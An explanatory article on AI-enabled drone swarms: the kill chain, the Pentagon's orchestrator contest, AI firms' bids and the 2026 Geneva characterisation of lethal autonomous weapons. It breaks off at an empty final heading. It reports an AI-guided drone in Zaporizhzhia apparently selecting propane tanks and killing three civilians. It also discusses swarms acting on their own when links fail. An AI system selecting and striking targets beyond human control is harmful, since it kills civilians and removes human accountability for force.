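# Human control and lethality in AI-enabled drone swarms: the debate over offensive use

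## How an attack is decided, and which parts a machine can take over

An AI-enabled drone is an uncrewed vehicle that uses artificial intelligence for some part of its work, such as finding its way or recognising objects. Armed forces use such drones to scout, to intercept incoming weapons and to attack. Even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain, unless it follows a preprogrammed route, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. Several armies are trying to enable one person to direct a whole group. The Polish technology site Chip.pl, in *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026), reported a US test with live warheads in which a single soldier supervised three small drones as they struck three separate targets at once. The soldier had no joystick and gave the group only general orders.

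A person directing many armed drones can decide some parts of an attack and hand over the rest to machines. A Pentagon official said in January 2026 that the way people and drones work together would affect the drones' lethality, which in military usage covers the destruction of equipment as well as the killing of people. Diplomats in Geneva care about the same interaction because they want someone to remain answerable for each use of force. They have talked for more than a decade and in November 2026 gave themselves two more years, as Anews reported in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Lethality and accountability are both hard to discuss if an attack is treated as a single event.

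### The steps of an attack

The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on an unplanned target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers call this sequence the kill chain. The names are slightly misleading because the decision to attack is mostly made in the "target" step, not at the moment of firing.

Finding means detecting something that might be a target. Commanders decide where to look and what matters most, and software can do much of the looking. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives the example of Project Maven, a US programme that searches hours of drone video for possible threats.

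Fixing means establishing what the thing is and exactly where it is. In this step, software compares sensor data with a target profile, a stored description such as a shape or a heat pattern, and anything else that matches the profile will also pass. Kayser and Pletsch recall an algorithm that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. A mistake like this carries into later steps, so whoever approves the strike may be approving a label that software attached.

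Tracking keeps the sensors on the target. If they lose it, the staff have to fix its position again, and perhaps find it again. Software can also do this step, which involves less judgement than the steps before and after it.

In the step that the Air Force calls "target", staff choose a weapon, estimate the damage to civilians, check the law of war, their own rules of engagement and the list of places they must not strike, and then obtain approval. It can be the longest of the six steps. The US Army's FIRESTORM software, another of Kayser and Pletsch's examples, helps by recommending which weapon to use against which threat, and an operator can send the order within seconds. In Chinese state television footage, a system named Atlas reportedly went further by picking out the command vehicle from three similar-looking vehicles in a strike zone and sending drones after it. SlashGear, in *China's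 New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, cautions that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and experts close to the state.

Engaging a target means confirming that it is hostile, giving the order to attack and carrying it out. The Air Force wants whoever has the best view of the situation to hold the authority to engage. That authority may pass down to an aircrew, along with criteria for releasing the weapon, or stay above the theatre commander if the target is sensitive. Some aircraft, including armed drones that recognise targets, can both detect a target and attack it. With these aircraft, finding and fixing happen almost simultaneously, and the crew may be able to strike without a lengthy approval process.

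The last step is assessment, which means checking what the strike did and deciding whether to strike again. Drones can do this on board too. The Straits Times reports that Russian V2U attack drones have wings of different colours, which set the order of attack. If the second drone's camera shows that the first has missed, the second takes over the first drone's target.

InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian-language account of an article by the reporter Katrina Manson, describes a demonstration in which a person and software divided the work of an attack. On a farm in Maryland, the company Auterion flew five small quadcopters at a working Cold War tank. The operator enlarged the picture from the lead drone's camera, marked five patches of pixels on the tank and pressed one button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres without further steering, each tracking its own patch, and hit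 the tank one after another with chalk in place of explosive. They would have followed the tank if it had driven off. Engineers call this automated final approach terminal guidance. The operator identified the tank, selected it and approved the strike, while software handled the tracking and the final approach.

### Three kinds of drone

Drones can be sorted by which steps of the kill chain a person controls, regardless of how sophisticated the drones are. With a remotely piloted drone, a person chooses the target and fires, even if software helps with navigation. With an AI-assisted drone, such as the Maryland quadcopters, software may pick out objects, follow them or recommend an attack, but a person still decides whether to use force.

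The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that after a person activates the weapon, a sensor reading that fits the target profile triggers the strike. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which specific person or object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

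This definition doesn't require AI. Landmines meet it, and so do some guns that defend ships against missiles. The ICRC excludes software that only navigates, so a drone could fly itself across a country without being an autonomous weapon. It also excludes software that locks on to a target somebody has already defined, and programs that advise a human decision-maker.

The difference between the second and third kinds can be very small. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, a summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, quotes an officer whose unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times: "You set the target and they do the rest." The software determines which drone attacks first and when. The officer's description fits two different cases. If "the target" means a particular vehicle, a person has selected it, but if it means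 any vehicle of a certain type in a certain field, the machine makes the selection. A Swedish test in January 2026 was a clearer case. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a drone that found, ranked, selected and struck a target within limits that people had drawn on a map. Because no person picked the target, the drone acted as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

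A drone can also change from one kind to another in flight. In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 quadcopters hidden in trucks. Pilots flew them remotely, but if the signal failed, software trained on pictures of bombers took over, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. Kayser and Pletsch note that where an operator must now approve each attack, a manufacturer could easily remove that requirement. A drone's kind therefore often depends on its settings, and an outsider may not be able to identify it by examining the hardware. In September 2026, states in Geneva agreed on the elements of their own definition, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons.

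### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe these differences in terms of a loop. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack without that person's decision. Under definitions Human Rights Watch published in 2012, a human is "on the loop" if the machine selects targets and applies force while an operator supervises and can override it, and "out of the loop" if the machine does so without human input. The organisation counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was on the loop but supervised so little that the weapon was in effect out of the loop.

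The labels are not legal categories, so applying one to a weapon does not release anyone from a duty under the law of war. Outlook India, an Indian news magazine, points out that states have never universally agreed on the labels as classifications, and that the real degree of control depends on the weapon's design, how a force deploys it and whether an operator has a chance to intervene.

Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) identifies a more basic problem, which is that people who use the phrase "human in the loop" seldom specify which loop they mean. It might be a general's decision to open a campaign or a pilot's decision to fire. *Principles into Practice*, a British text on military ethics, adds that human involvement can change during an operation, as it did for any Spiderweb pilot who lost the signal. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026)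 argues for dropping the idea altogether, because it suited simple systems whose steps ran in sequence and now mostly reassures people that somebody is accountable.

That seems right for swarms. The Maryland operator was in the loop when the tank was chosen but not during the steering that followed. A reader learns more from knowing who carried out each step than from any one label for the whole system.

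### Swarms, salvos and light shows

Drones that only follow routes planned before launch are not a swarm, however many fly at once. In June 2025 Iran launched a salvo of more than 100 drones, including Shahed-136s, some 1,700 kilometres towards Israel. Crews load a Shahed's route before launch, and it usually can't send information back or receive a new course, though Scientific American notes that some of those in Russian service reportedly carry communication equipment. The strength of such a salvo is that the defender has to deal with many cheap drones at once. A Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000, while a missile of similar range can cost more than $1 million. Drone light shows also follow motions planned in advance, although they look far better coordinated.

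In a swarm in the strict sense, the drones exchange sensor data and change what they do in response. Kayser and Pletsch argue that most public shows and military demonstrations don't meet this definition, because either a person steers the drones remotely or the drones fly a programmed formation. The US Government Accountability Office's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023) uses the term more loosely. It includes groups of as few as three coordinated drones and accepts predefined flight paths as one method of control, so a light show counts as a simple swarm. News reports also tend to use the term loosely.

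The strict sense matters here because it concerns who divides up the work during an attack. Simple ways of dividing targets among weapons are old. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile entered service more than 20 years ago, and in a salvo the first missile goes for the highest-priority target, the second for the next, and so on. In US Air Force trials in 2021, four bombs dropped together exchanged data to divide up the targets. Auterion's Nemyx software, which ran the three-drone test with live warheads, is an application installed on every drone. It organises the attack by priorities people have set. If the link to the operator fails completely, each drone carries on with its task.

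In a centralised swarm, one unit assigns the tasks, while in a decentralised swarm the drones divide them up through something like a vote or an auction, in which the best-placed drone wins the job. Decentralised swarms need less contact with the operator and have no single point that an enemy can jam, which is a large part of their appeal. They are also harder to predict, because the group's behaviour can arise from the drones' reactions to one another and a fault in one drone may spread to the others.

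### Offence, defence and three legal duties

Offensive use means an attack that the user starts. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone struck a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India, operators directed the drone to the station, and its onboard software then selected what to hit, apparently propane tanks. The finding is based on recovered wreckage and on information from Ukrainian officials and specialists. Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

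Defensive use means stopping a weapon that is already on its way. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described a new interceptor drone that can carry out much of the interception of a Shahed by itself, but only after an operator has selected the target and given the command. In this pair of cases, the defensive drone left the choice of target to a person, while the offensive one reportedly did not. Historically, defensive weapons have tended to be the ones that chose their own targets. Early autonomous weapons were mainly air defences such as the Goalkeeper and Phalanx guns. Kayser and Pletsch explain that these caused less worry because they stayed in one place, had their users beside them and fired at a simple class of object, projectiles in the sky.

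Legally the difference counts for less than one might expect. Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". The same three duties therefore apply to the interceptor and to the drone over the gas station:

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
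- **Proportionality:** they may not launch an attack if they should expect it to harm civilians excessively in relation to the concrete military advantage.
- **Precautions:** they must do everything feasible to verify the target, to spare civilians and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

People owe these duties and must perform them at a particular moment, but with an autonomous weapon it is not obvious which moment that is. The ICRC holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, since nobody has to intervene after that, though it concedes that views differ. If so, the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active. That may be manageable for a weapon that reacts only to the signature of a certain type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match. It is much harder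 for a weapon that targets the utility trucks enemy soldiers have borrowed, because civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape.

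## The Pentagon's claim that human-machine interaction affects lethality

In January 2026 the Pentagon offered prizes worth up to $100 million for software that lets a commander give orders to a whole fleet of drones and learn what they are doing. It calls the software an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which turns the commander's spoken or written intent into instructions for many vehicles. These may be aircraft, boats or ground robots from different makers.

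The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) launched the contest with the US Navy on 13 January, according to the DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). DIU brings commercial technology into the armed forces. DAWG carries on the work of Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of drones quickly. Replicator missed an important delivery goal, but Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* argues that buying drones is a smaller problem than finding people to operate them, because US commanders can't spare the troops to fly drones one at a time, as Ukrainian units do.

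### What Dodd and Donovan said

Michael Dodd, then DIU's acting deputy director, said the contest would produce a "human-machine interaction layer", meaning software that sits between the operator and the vehicles. He expected this software to "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness of these systems". He was claiming that the same drones with the same warheads will destroy more if people and drones exchange information better. Dodd gave no figures and did not explain how this would happen. He also said the drones "are nothing without the intelligence and experience of the operator", which suggests that the gain should come from better use of human judgement.

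Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, then director of DAWG, called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". He wanted people to direct drones in plain language, stating the effects they want, the limits, the timing and the priorities, instead of clicking through menus. He also wanted US forces to act faster, "to overwhelm our adversaries".

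These wishes can conflict, because understanding what twenty drones are doing takes time. Donovan did not say which should take priority. The understanding Donovan asked for is also only part of control, because an operator may understand what a drone is doing and still be unable to stop it.

### What the orchestrator has to do

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes sample orders from DIU's guidance for companies, such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", meaning a staggered diagonal line. To carry out this order, the software has to turn speech into text, work out what task the text describes, give each of the five craft a position and send each one instructions it can execute. Breaking Defense expects voice to be the hardest part, but soldiers want it because in combat they would rather have their hands on a weapon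 than on a keyboard.

Other orders leave more to the software. In *Team Players*, Strachan cites one of DIU's examples: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure". Here the orchestrator must plan a route and keep revising it as the vessel moves. Another sample order tells the craft to hold position and save battery until someone gives them a new task, "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". This order involves a judgement about targets as well as movement, since someone or something has to decide what counts as a threat. A person makes that judgement if the operator defines the threat precisely or confirms it when it appears, but the software makes it if it compares whatever crosses the line with a stored profile. The order also doesn't specify what the craft should do once a threat has crossed.

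According to NextGen Defense, the vehicles must stay within limits the operator has set, and the orchestrator must combine data from the entire fleet in real time. Companies may supply only software, which must work with vehicles the military already owns.

Jamming or terrain can cut the operator off, so under the guidance the orchestrator must keep working through intermittent connections, and it may eventually have to run in the field without cloud access. It must also give operators a realistic picture of the state of communications and of what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control".

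Suppose an operator sees six drones on a map and orders them to stop. If the link is dead and the positions on the map are three minutes old, the drones carry on while the operator believes they have stopped. A display that showed the dead link and the age of the positions would let the operator warn nearby troops or hold back the next launch, but not stop the drones. The requirement is sensible, but it also implies that Donovan's "always" cannot be met. During a loss of contact, an operator can know what the drones' instructions were, and perhaps what they are likely to do, but not what they are doing.

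DIU divided the contest into rounds it calls sprints. Companies that fail a sprint are eliminated, and those that perform well can go straight to contracts for fielding the software. The first of five phases involves only software, and real vehicles come later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition*, later stages call for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination".

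The first of those phrases presumably means that the vehicles share information about targets. The second is less clear and could cover everything from take-off to a strike, or just to the end of a flight. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* takes the two phrases to mean target acquisition and then engagement, which is the natural reading given their order.

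### Whether the contest is for offensive drones

Katrina Manson of Bloomberg wrote in the Los Angeles Times article that Dodd's sentence "made clear the effort would be for offensive purposes". A later Bloomberg article, which appeared in India as ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), uses the slightly more careful verb "indicate" to describe what the official said about this purpose.

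Dodd's sentence does not establish that the fleet is meant for offensive use, because the military would also call an interceptor that brings down a Shahed lethal. The 2018 US National Defense Strategy placed both missile defence and logistics under the heading "Build a More Lethal Force". The Drone Dominance Program, another Pentagon effort, runs a Lethality Prize Challenge in which a "lethal payload" is a warhead together with its arming device and communications. A soldier could use such a payload to start an attack or to stop one. Dodd's sentence does show that the Pentagon expects at least some vehicles in the fleet to destroy things, or to help others do so.

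Donovan's statement is better evidence of an offensive purpose. Donovan spoke of acting "at a time and place of our choosing", and someone defending against incoming drones doesn't get to choose either. But Donovan called the action "effects", which in military language can include jamming as well as strikes, so the remark doesn't show that every use would be an attack. The later stages of the contest are weaker evidence of an offensive purpose, since a group of interceptors would also need to share information about targets.

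In a September 2026 speech quoted in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026), Hegseth, the defence secretary, described the wider plan more bluntly, calling for "mass drones" that "impose unrelenting pressure on an adversary". Bloomberg's conclusion is probably right, but this speech supports it better than the sentence Bloomberg cited.

An offensive purpose would still not settle who chooses the targets. Manson describes the aim as swarms that can make decisions and carry out missions without human intervention, a description that DIU's announcement doesn't contain. The announcement is silent on several points that matter more than the word lethality:

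- whether a person will select each target or approve each strike
- whether the orchestrator may pass on an order to attack without first asking for confirmation
- whether the targets will include people as well as equipment
- what happens to an approved strike if the link then fails

### How an interface could make drones more lethal

Dodd's claim is plausible because better human-machine interaction could raise lethality in several ways. These ways affect human control differently, but Dodd's sentence does not distinguish among them.

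The simplest way for human-machine interaction to increase lethality is to let each person direct more drones. Five pilots who each control one drone can attack with five, but if each can direct ten, they can attack with fifty. This tends to reduce control over any single strike, because each person has to divide their attention among more drones. Suppose a proper look at a target takes 15 seconds. Three targets then take 45 seconds, and twenty take five minutes. Either some drones wait, or the operator looks less carefully, or the unit needs more operators and loses part of what it gained.

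Faster orders also increase lethality, because a target that moves every two minutes will escape a slow attacker. Kiến Thức's *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu* reports that Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, wants to shorten the kill chain until the decision to strike comes faster than the enemy can react.

An interface can save time in expressing a decision or in making it. Replacing thirty clicks with a spoken order doesn't reduce human control. The operator could use the time saved to check the target again, and could send an order to stop as quickly as an order to attack. Control suffers when a force uses all the saved time to strike sooner and gets used to a pace that leaves no time for checks. Voice control may not save time, though. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* raises the possibility that it merely adds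 another layer to the interface.

If drones misinterpret fewer orders, lethality and control should both increase. A drone that flies to the wrong bridge wastes its warhead, and the person who named the right bridge has lost control of it. But it isn't clear that plain-language orders would reduce these errors, because a click on a map usually has only one meaning. Strachan warns that language models fill gaps and make assumptions, so a small change in phrasing could change what the machines do. Strachan also thinks people should state, limit and be able to revoke any authority they delegate, and that the orchestrator should never infer it. One remedy would be for the orchestrator to repeat its interpretation and wait for confirmation, but that would reduce the speed that Donovan wants.

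Lastly, the drones could hit better-chosen targets. Twenty drones that strike command posts and air defences do more damage than twenty that strike the nearest trucks. If the interface combines what all the drones see into a clearer picture, the operator can choose better targets and stay in control. But the software might instead rank targets for an operator who approves them with little scrutiny, or select them itself. Lethality might then rise as much or more while the operator decides less, so a count of destroyed targets would not show how much control the operator had.

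### The same phrase in Geneva

Arms-control diplomats also write about human-machine interaction, but as a way to ensure that weapons are used lawfully. In 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place, endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States was among them. Under principle (c), human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of such weapons complies with international law, particularly the law of war. The interaction may take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life. How much is needed, and of what quality, depends on the circumstances and on the weapon as a whole.

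Dodd's interaction layer is a product that an operator uses during a mission. The Geneva phrase covers far more, including an engineer's choice of target profile, the tests before a weapon enters service, the training of its users and a commander's decision about where to switch it on. An orchestrator could supply at most part of this interaction.

The two uses also have different standards of success. An official who wants lethality would count the targets destroyed, perhaps per drone or per minute. A lawyer applying principle (c) would check whether someone had verified the targets and weighed the likely harm to civilians, and could have called off the attack.

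An operator might tell a swarm to "destroy the trucks at the crossroads". Ten drones hit ten trucks within a minute, and the screen shows ten hits. The operator never saw the trucks and had no other information about who was in them, although the drones could have sent pictures. This interface does very well by Dodd's standard, but it fails the Geneva standard because nobody took the feasible step of checking the trucks, and it would fail even if all ten turned out to be full of ammunition.

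Another interface might show the operator a picture of each truck and wait for a decision. If the operator rejects four trucks that seem to carry families and approves three while the other three drive away, the swarm hits only three of the ten. That is a poor score, but the attack is much easier to defend in law.

A commander could object that nobody wanted lethality that meant hitting refugees, and that the first interface wasted four drones. This objection is fair, and it is the best argument that a good interface can serve both lethality and human control. The argument holds as long as checking targets mostly prevents waste, but it fails when checking takes time the attacker doesn't have or needs a connection the enemy has jammed.

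A count of hits reveals little about who chose the targets, as one real demonstration shows. On 8 January 2026, five days before the contest opened, the US military held the first experiment in Swarm Forge, a programme to develop autonomous swarms. Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon's video shows a lead drone and three expendable attack drones striking three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator says the lead drone "will identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, whose software coordinated the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

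The accounts may be compatible if the drone found the tanks and a person then picked them. Taken literally, though, the narrator's account is that the machine chose the tanks, and Auterion's is that a person did. Lethality was three tanks out of three in either case. The difference matters a good deal for principle (c), at least outside a test range, since nobody will have checked in advance that everything shaped like a tank is one.

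Auterion has described the division of work between operator and software in more than one way. In its test of three drones with live warheads at Camp Blanding in Florida, which the company called an early preview of Swarm Forge, the operator designated the targets and permitted the attack, while software handled navigation and the final approach, according to Soha's *Một người Mỹ điều khiển 3 UAV tấn công cùng lúc*. Later in 2026, however, Meier said that the AI chooses a target and a person must confirm it, according to RTVI's *Bloomberg: на ферме в США испытали автономный рой ударных дронов*. A system that skipped the confirmation would be technically possible. Auterion is one of 27 companies that the Pentagon picked for Swarm Forge, along with Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Palantir.

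### Who entered the contest, and on what terms

Most of what the public knows about the entrants comes from Bloomberg, which relied on documents and unnamed sources. Its *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's SpaceX and its AI subsidiary, xAI, were competing. The Decoder says the two companies are working on the whole project together. In 2015 Musk signed an open letter against autonomous weapons. Digi24's *Concurs secret al Pentagonului* says he argued for a ban on offensive ones that select and attack their own targets without meaningful human control. Whether the contest leads to such weapons depends on the points that DIU's announcement left open.

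OpenAI's part is narrower. The company did not submit a bid, but two of the winning bids included its open-source model. The defence contractor Applied Intuition led one of them and supplies its interface and some of the digital commands. Noda AI supplies the software that controls the drones, and Sierra Nevada Corporation handles the integration. A diagram shows OpenAI's model between the operator and the machines. Manson's sources said the model would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, handle weapons or have authority over targets.

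Several people familiar with the contest told Manson that generative AI, the kind that produces text and other content, should translate orders but not control how the drones behave. Language models can present invented information as fact, and these people worried about a model turning speech into operational decisions with no human in the loop. Even some defence officials were alarmed by the idea of chatbots in weapons platforms.

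Translating an order is easy to separate from making a decision in some cases and hard in others. "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", another Pentagon sample, refers to uncrewed boats and leaves a translator almost nothing to decide. But if a model translates "threat" in the order about a threat crossing Line Bravo into a list of vehicle types, it also helps decide what the drones may treat as hostile. Restricting the model to translation therefore protects human control only if the operator, or someone else with authority, has already defined such words.

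Google got through the selection, but after an internal ethics review it told the government on 11 February that it would not continue, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. Its official reason was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said that the company wanted to concentrate on projects where its models are most effective, and did not address questions about the review. Ethical concerns and resourcing may both have played a part, but the records that Bloomberg saw do not show how much each counted. Some Google staff who had worked on the bid were disappointed.

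Anthropic submitted a bid but was not selected. ThePrint reports that the company proposed using its Claude model to translate a commander's intent and coordinate the fleet, with no role in targeting or weapons decisions. One person familiar with the bid said the company thought this stayed within its ban on fully autonomous weapons because a human could still monitor the system and stop it. That argument depends on a working link to the drones, and DIU told companies in its guidance not to rely on having one.

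### The programme in November 2026

The contest was supposed to last six months, but it was still running when the Pentagon gave an update on 19 November 2026. The Pentagon will publish the results once the contest is complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Ten months after Dodd's statement, the Pentagon had therefore released no figures showing whether any entry made drones more lethal.

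ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested the entries live and looked at whether they reduced the operator's workload and could bring different kinds of vehicles together. The department also wants operators to be able to understand what the vehicles are doing, which is part of what Donovan demanded. It did not say how it measures that understanding, or whether the tests included orders that the software misread and attacks that the operator tried to stop.

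Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps run the Pentagon's uncrewed-systems work, said that the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". Strasiser listed its benefits as less work for operators, quicker responses and more options for commanders. Less work per drone lets each person control more drones, and quicker responses mean faster attacks. Larger numbers of drones per person and faster attacks are the two sources of lethality hardest to combine with close control of each strike.

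Strasiser is also chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, which is preparing a new Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth wants in place by 1 October 2027. The command will have its own budget and authority to buy equipment. Turse reports that Hegseth suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. Gabe Murphy, an analyst at the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense, told Turse that the command's purpose was to cut out the oversight that autonomous systems badly need.

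## When a drone, and not a person, has chosen the target

The Pentagon has not announced who will choose the targets for the drones its orchestrator directs, and people disagree about what counts as choosing. In September 2026 the states in the Geneva talks agreed on a test for which weapons count as lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The test is in paragraph 25 of the report by their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which drafts texts by consensus. The states call it a working characterisation because they did not want to commit themselves to a legal definition. The test itself bans nothing, but the limits elsewhere in the report apply to the weapons that meet it.

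### What states agreed in September 2026

The report's text was still unpublished in October, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The debates over its wording are public, though, in automatic and unofficial transcripts such as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In substance, a LAWS is a combination of weapons and other components that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human being operating it. Three subparagraphs qualify this:

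- Under (a), a weapon can be a LAWS even if people fixed a set of potential targets, or their characteristics, in advance. It is not a LAWS when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets.
- Under (b), a weapon can be a LAWS even if somebody uses it in a way that kills no one, for instance to destroy a radar.
- Under (c), states remain free to change the characterisation later.

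The second half of (a) is the main addition since the draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). In that draft, subparagraph (a) had only one sentence, under which a weapon could still fall within the characterisation even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. It had no express exception for a target that a person had picked. A lawyer could have inferred one, because a person who picks a target has intervened in selecting it, but it was unclear whether that exception would cover a swarm that divides several picked targets among its drones.

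The December draft also described a LAWS as a "functionally integrated" combination. Britain complained that the phrase had no agreed definition, and on 31 August the chair proposed replacing it with "operate together". Pakistan accepted this on the understanding that it would cover components spread over separate units. That matters for swarms, because one drone may carry the camera and another the warhead.

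On 4 September, before the group adopted the paragraph, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out the understandings the group had worked from. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, and a weapon's purpose and primary function are irrelevant.

China, by contrast, had proposed covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It worried that broader wording could include equipment for lighting up or marking a battlefield, which might kill somebody in extreme circumstances. In den Bosch replied that the German 88-millimetre gun was designed to shoot down aircraft but turned out to be extremely good at destroying tanks.

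In den Bosch also argued that a "specific group of targets" is one that the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a category, and the system identifies the objects in that category and selects which to attack, the weapon remains a LAWS.

States had disagreed about the order of the words. Bangladesh, Colombia and Panama, among others, preferred "group of specific targets", which Bangladesh said would require a human to have determined each target in the group. In den Bosch refused, because "group of" would then add nothing to "specific targets". The chair's reading gives Bangladesh part of what it wanted. Under that reading, an army can't call "all tanks in this valley" a specific group, but it can attack a formation without having looked at every vehicle in it.

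### From a marked tank to a trained type

The easiest case is terminal guidance to a tank that a pilot has marked. The pilot chose the tank, usually seconds before impact, and knew what the camera showed at that moment. In November 2025, a Ukrainian drone hit a Russian tank under its own guidance after the radio link failed, according to Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology expert. A person had already selected the tank. If the software can only follow what the pilot marks, the drone cannot select a target and is not a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS).

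Even with terminal guidance, it is less clear that a person chose the target when the software also finds the vehicle. In September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Ukraine's defence ministry tested drones whose software had to find a moving light armoured vehicle, lock on from at least 500 metres and complete the attack without the pilot steering. The ministry said that a human decides whether to use the technology, but deciding to use it is different from choosing a vehicle. If five vehicles are in view and the pilot doesn't confirm the one the software has locked on to, the software has chosen the target.

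Suppose an operator sees three tanks and marks them as targets, and a swarm divides them among its drones. The operator chose all three tanks. The software decided only which drone would hit which one, and the operator has little reason to care about that. The tanks are a specific group on anyone's reading, including Bangladesh's. According to Auterion, the Swarm Forge experiment worked this way.

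It is harder to say whether a person chose the target when the operator selects a group but not its members. Weapons designers had this idea long before drone swarms. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes an American missile designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of targets that people had selected. Each submunition could then search for an armoured vehicle and attack it without human intervention. If the group was a column of vehicles, the operator would have chosen it before launch and known roughly what it consisted of. But an armoured ambulance travelling with the column would be in danger even though no one had chosen to attack it.

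US military policy has a category for such weapons. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. The Geneva text has nearly the same exception for groups, but it refers to what a weapon is capable of doing rather than what it is intended to do.

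A harder case is the sample order from the Pentagon's contest that tells craft to hold position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Suppose the operator adds an instruction to attack. If the operator is watching two enemy patrol boats and tells the drones to sink either of them if it crosses, the operator has chosen the targets and left the timing to the drones. But if the order is to sink any armed boat that crosses, the operator has chosen a category and the drones will choose the boat, which may not have left harbour when the operator gives the order.

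An operator who chooses the two named boats as targets also cannot know what will happen to them afterward. By the time one of them crosses the line, hours later, it may be carrying wounded sailors or flying a white flag. Ireland argued in Geneva that the operator's assessment loses value the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels.

To address this, In den Bosch proposed on 31 August that the exception should apply only if people also determined "the moment of engagement". Pakistan called this the most important improvement in the text. Singapore objected that nobody can specify exactly when a missile or torpedo will reach a moving target. Turkey warned that the change would make loitering munitions, which circle until they attack, count as LAWS even when a person had designated the target. Britain suggested "circumstances" instead of "moment", and the United States suggested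 "the timing of the attack". In another United Nations transcript, a delegation argued that the essential question was who determined the target, not when the weapon carried out that decision.

The understandings that In den Bosch read out four days later include nothing about timing. On those understandings alone, drones waiting for the two named boats would fall outside the characterisation however long they waited. This is a weakness because, after several hours, a person's choice of the boats is very weak evidence of whether an attack would still be lawful.

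The last case is a drone sent to an area to attack anything of a type it has been trained to recognise. A person chose the type, the area and the time of launch, perhaps an hour in advance, but did not know which object the drone would attack or whether it would find one. The first half of (a) describes this case, and the drone is a LAWS.

Even when a drone has chosen the target, people have helped select it. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that armies select targets by narrowing a pool of candidates in stages, and that an autonomous weapon takes over only some of the later stages. By then, someone has already decided, for example, that tanks are worth attacking and which valley to search for them. Sari would therefore define such weapons by how the operator and the machine divide the work, instead of treating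 "select" as one act.

Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object under attack, so a commander who knows only the category of target cannot complete the verification before launch. If the drone has no link to its operator, Sari concludes, only its software can make the final check. The ICRC, by contrast, wants people to complete the legal assessment before they activate the weapon.

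### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

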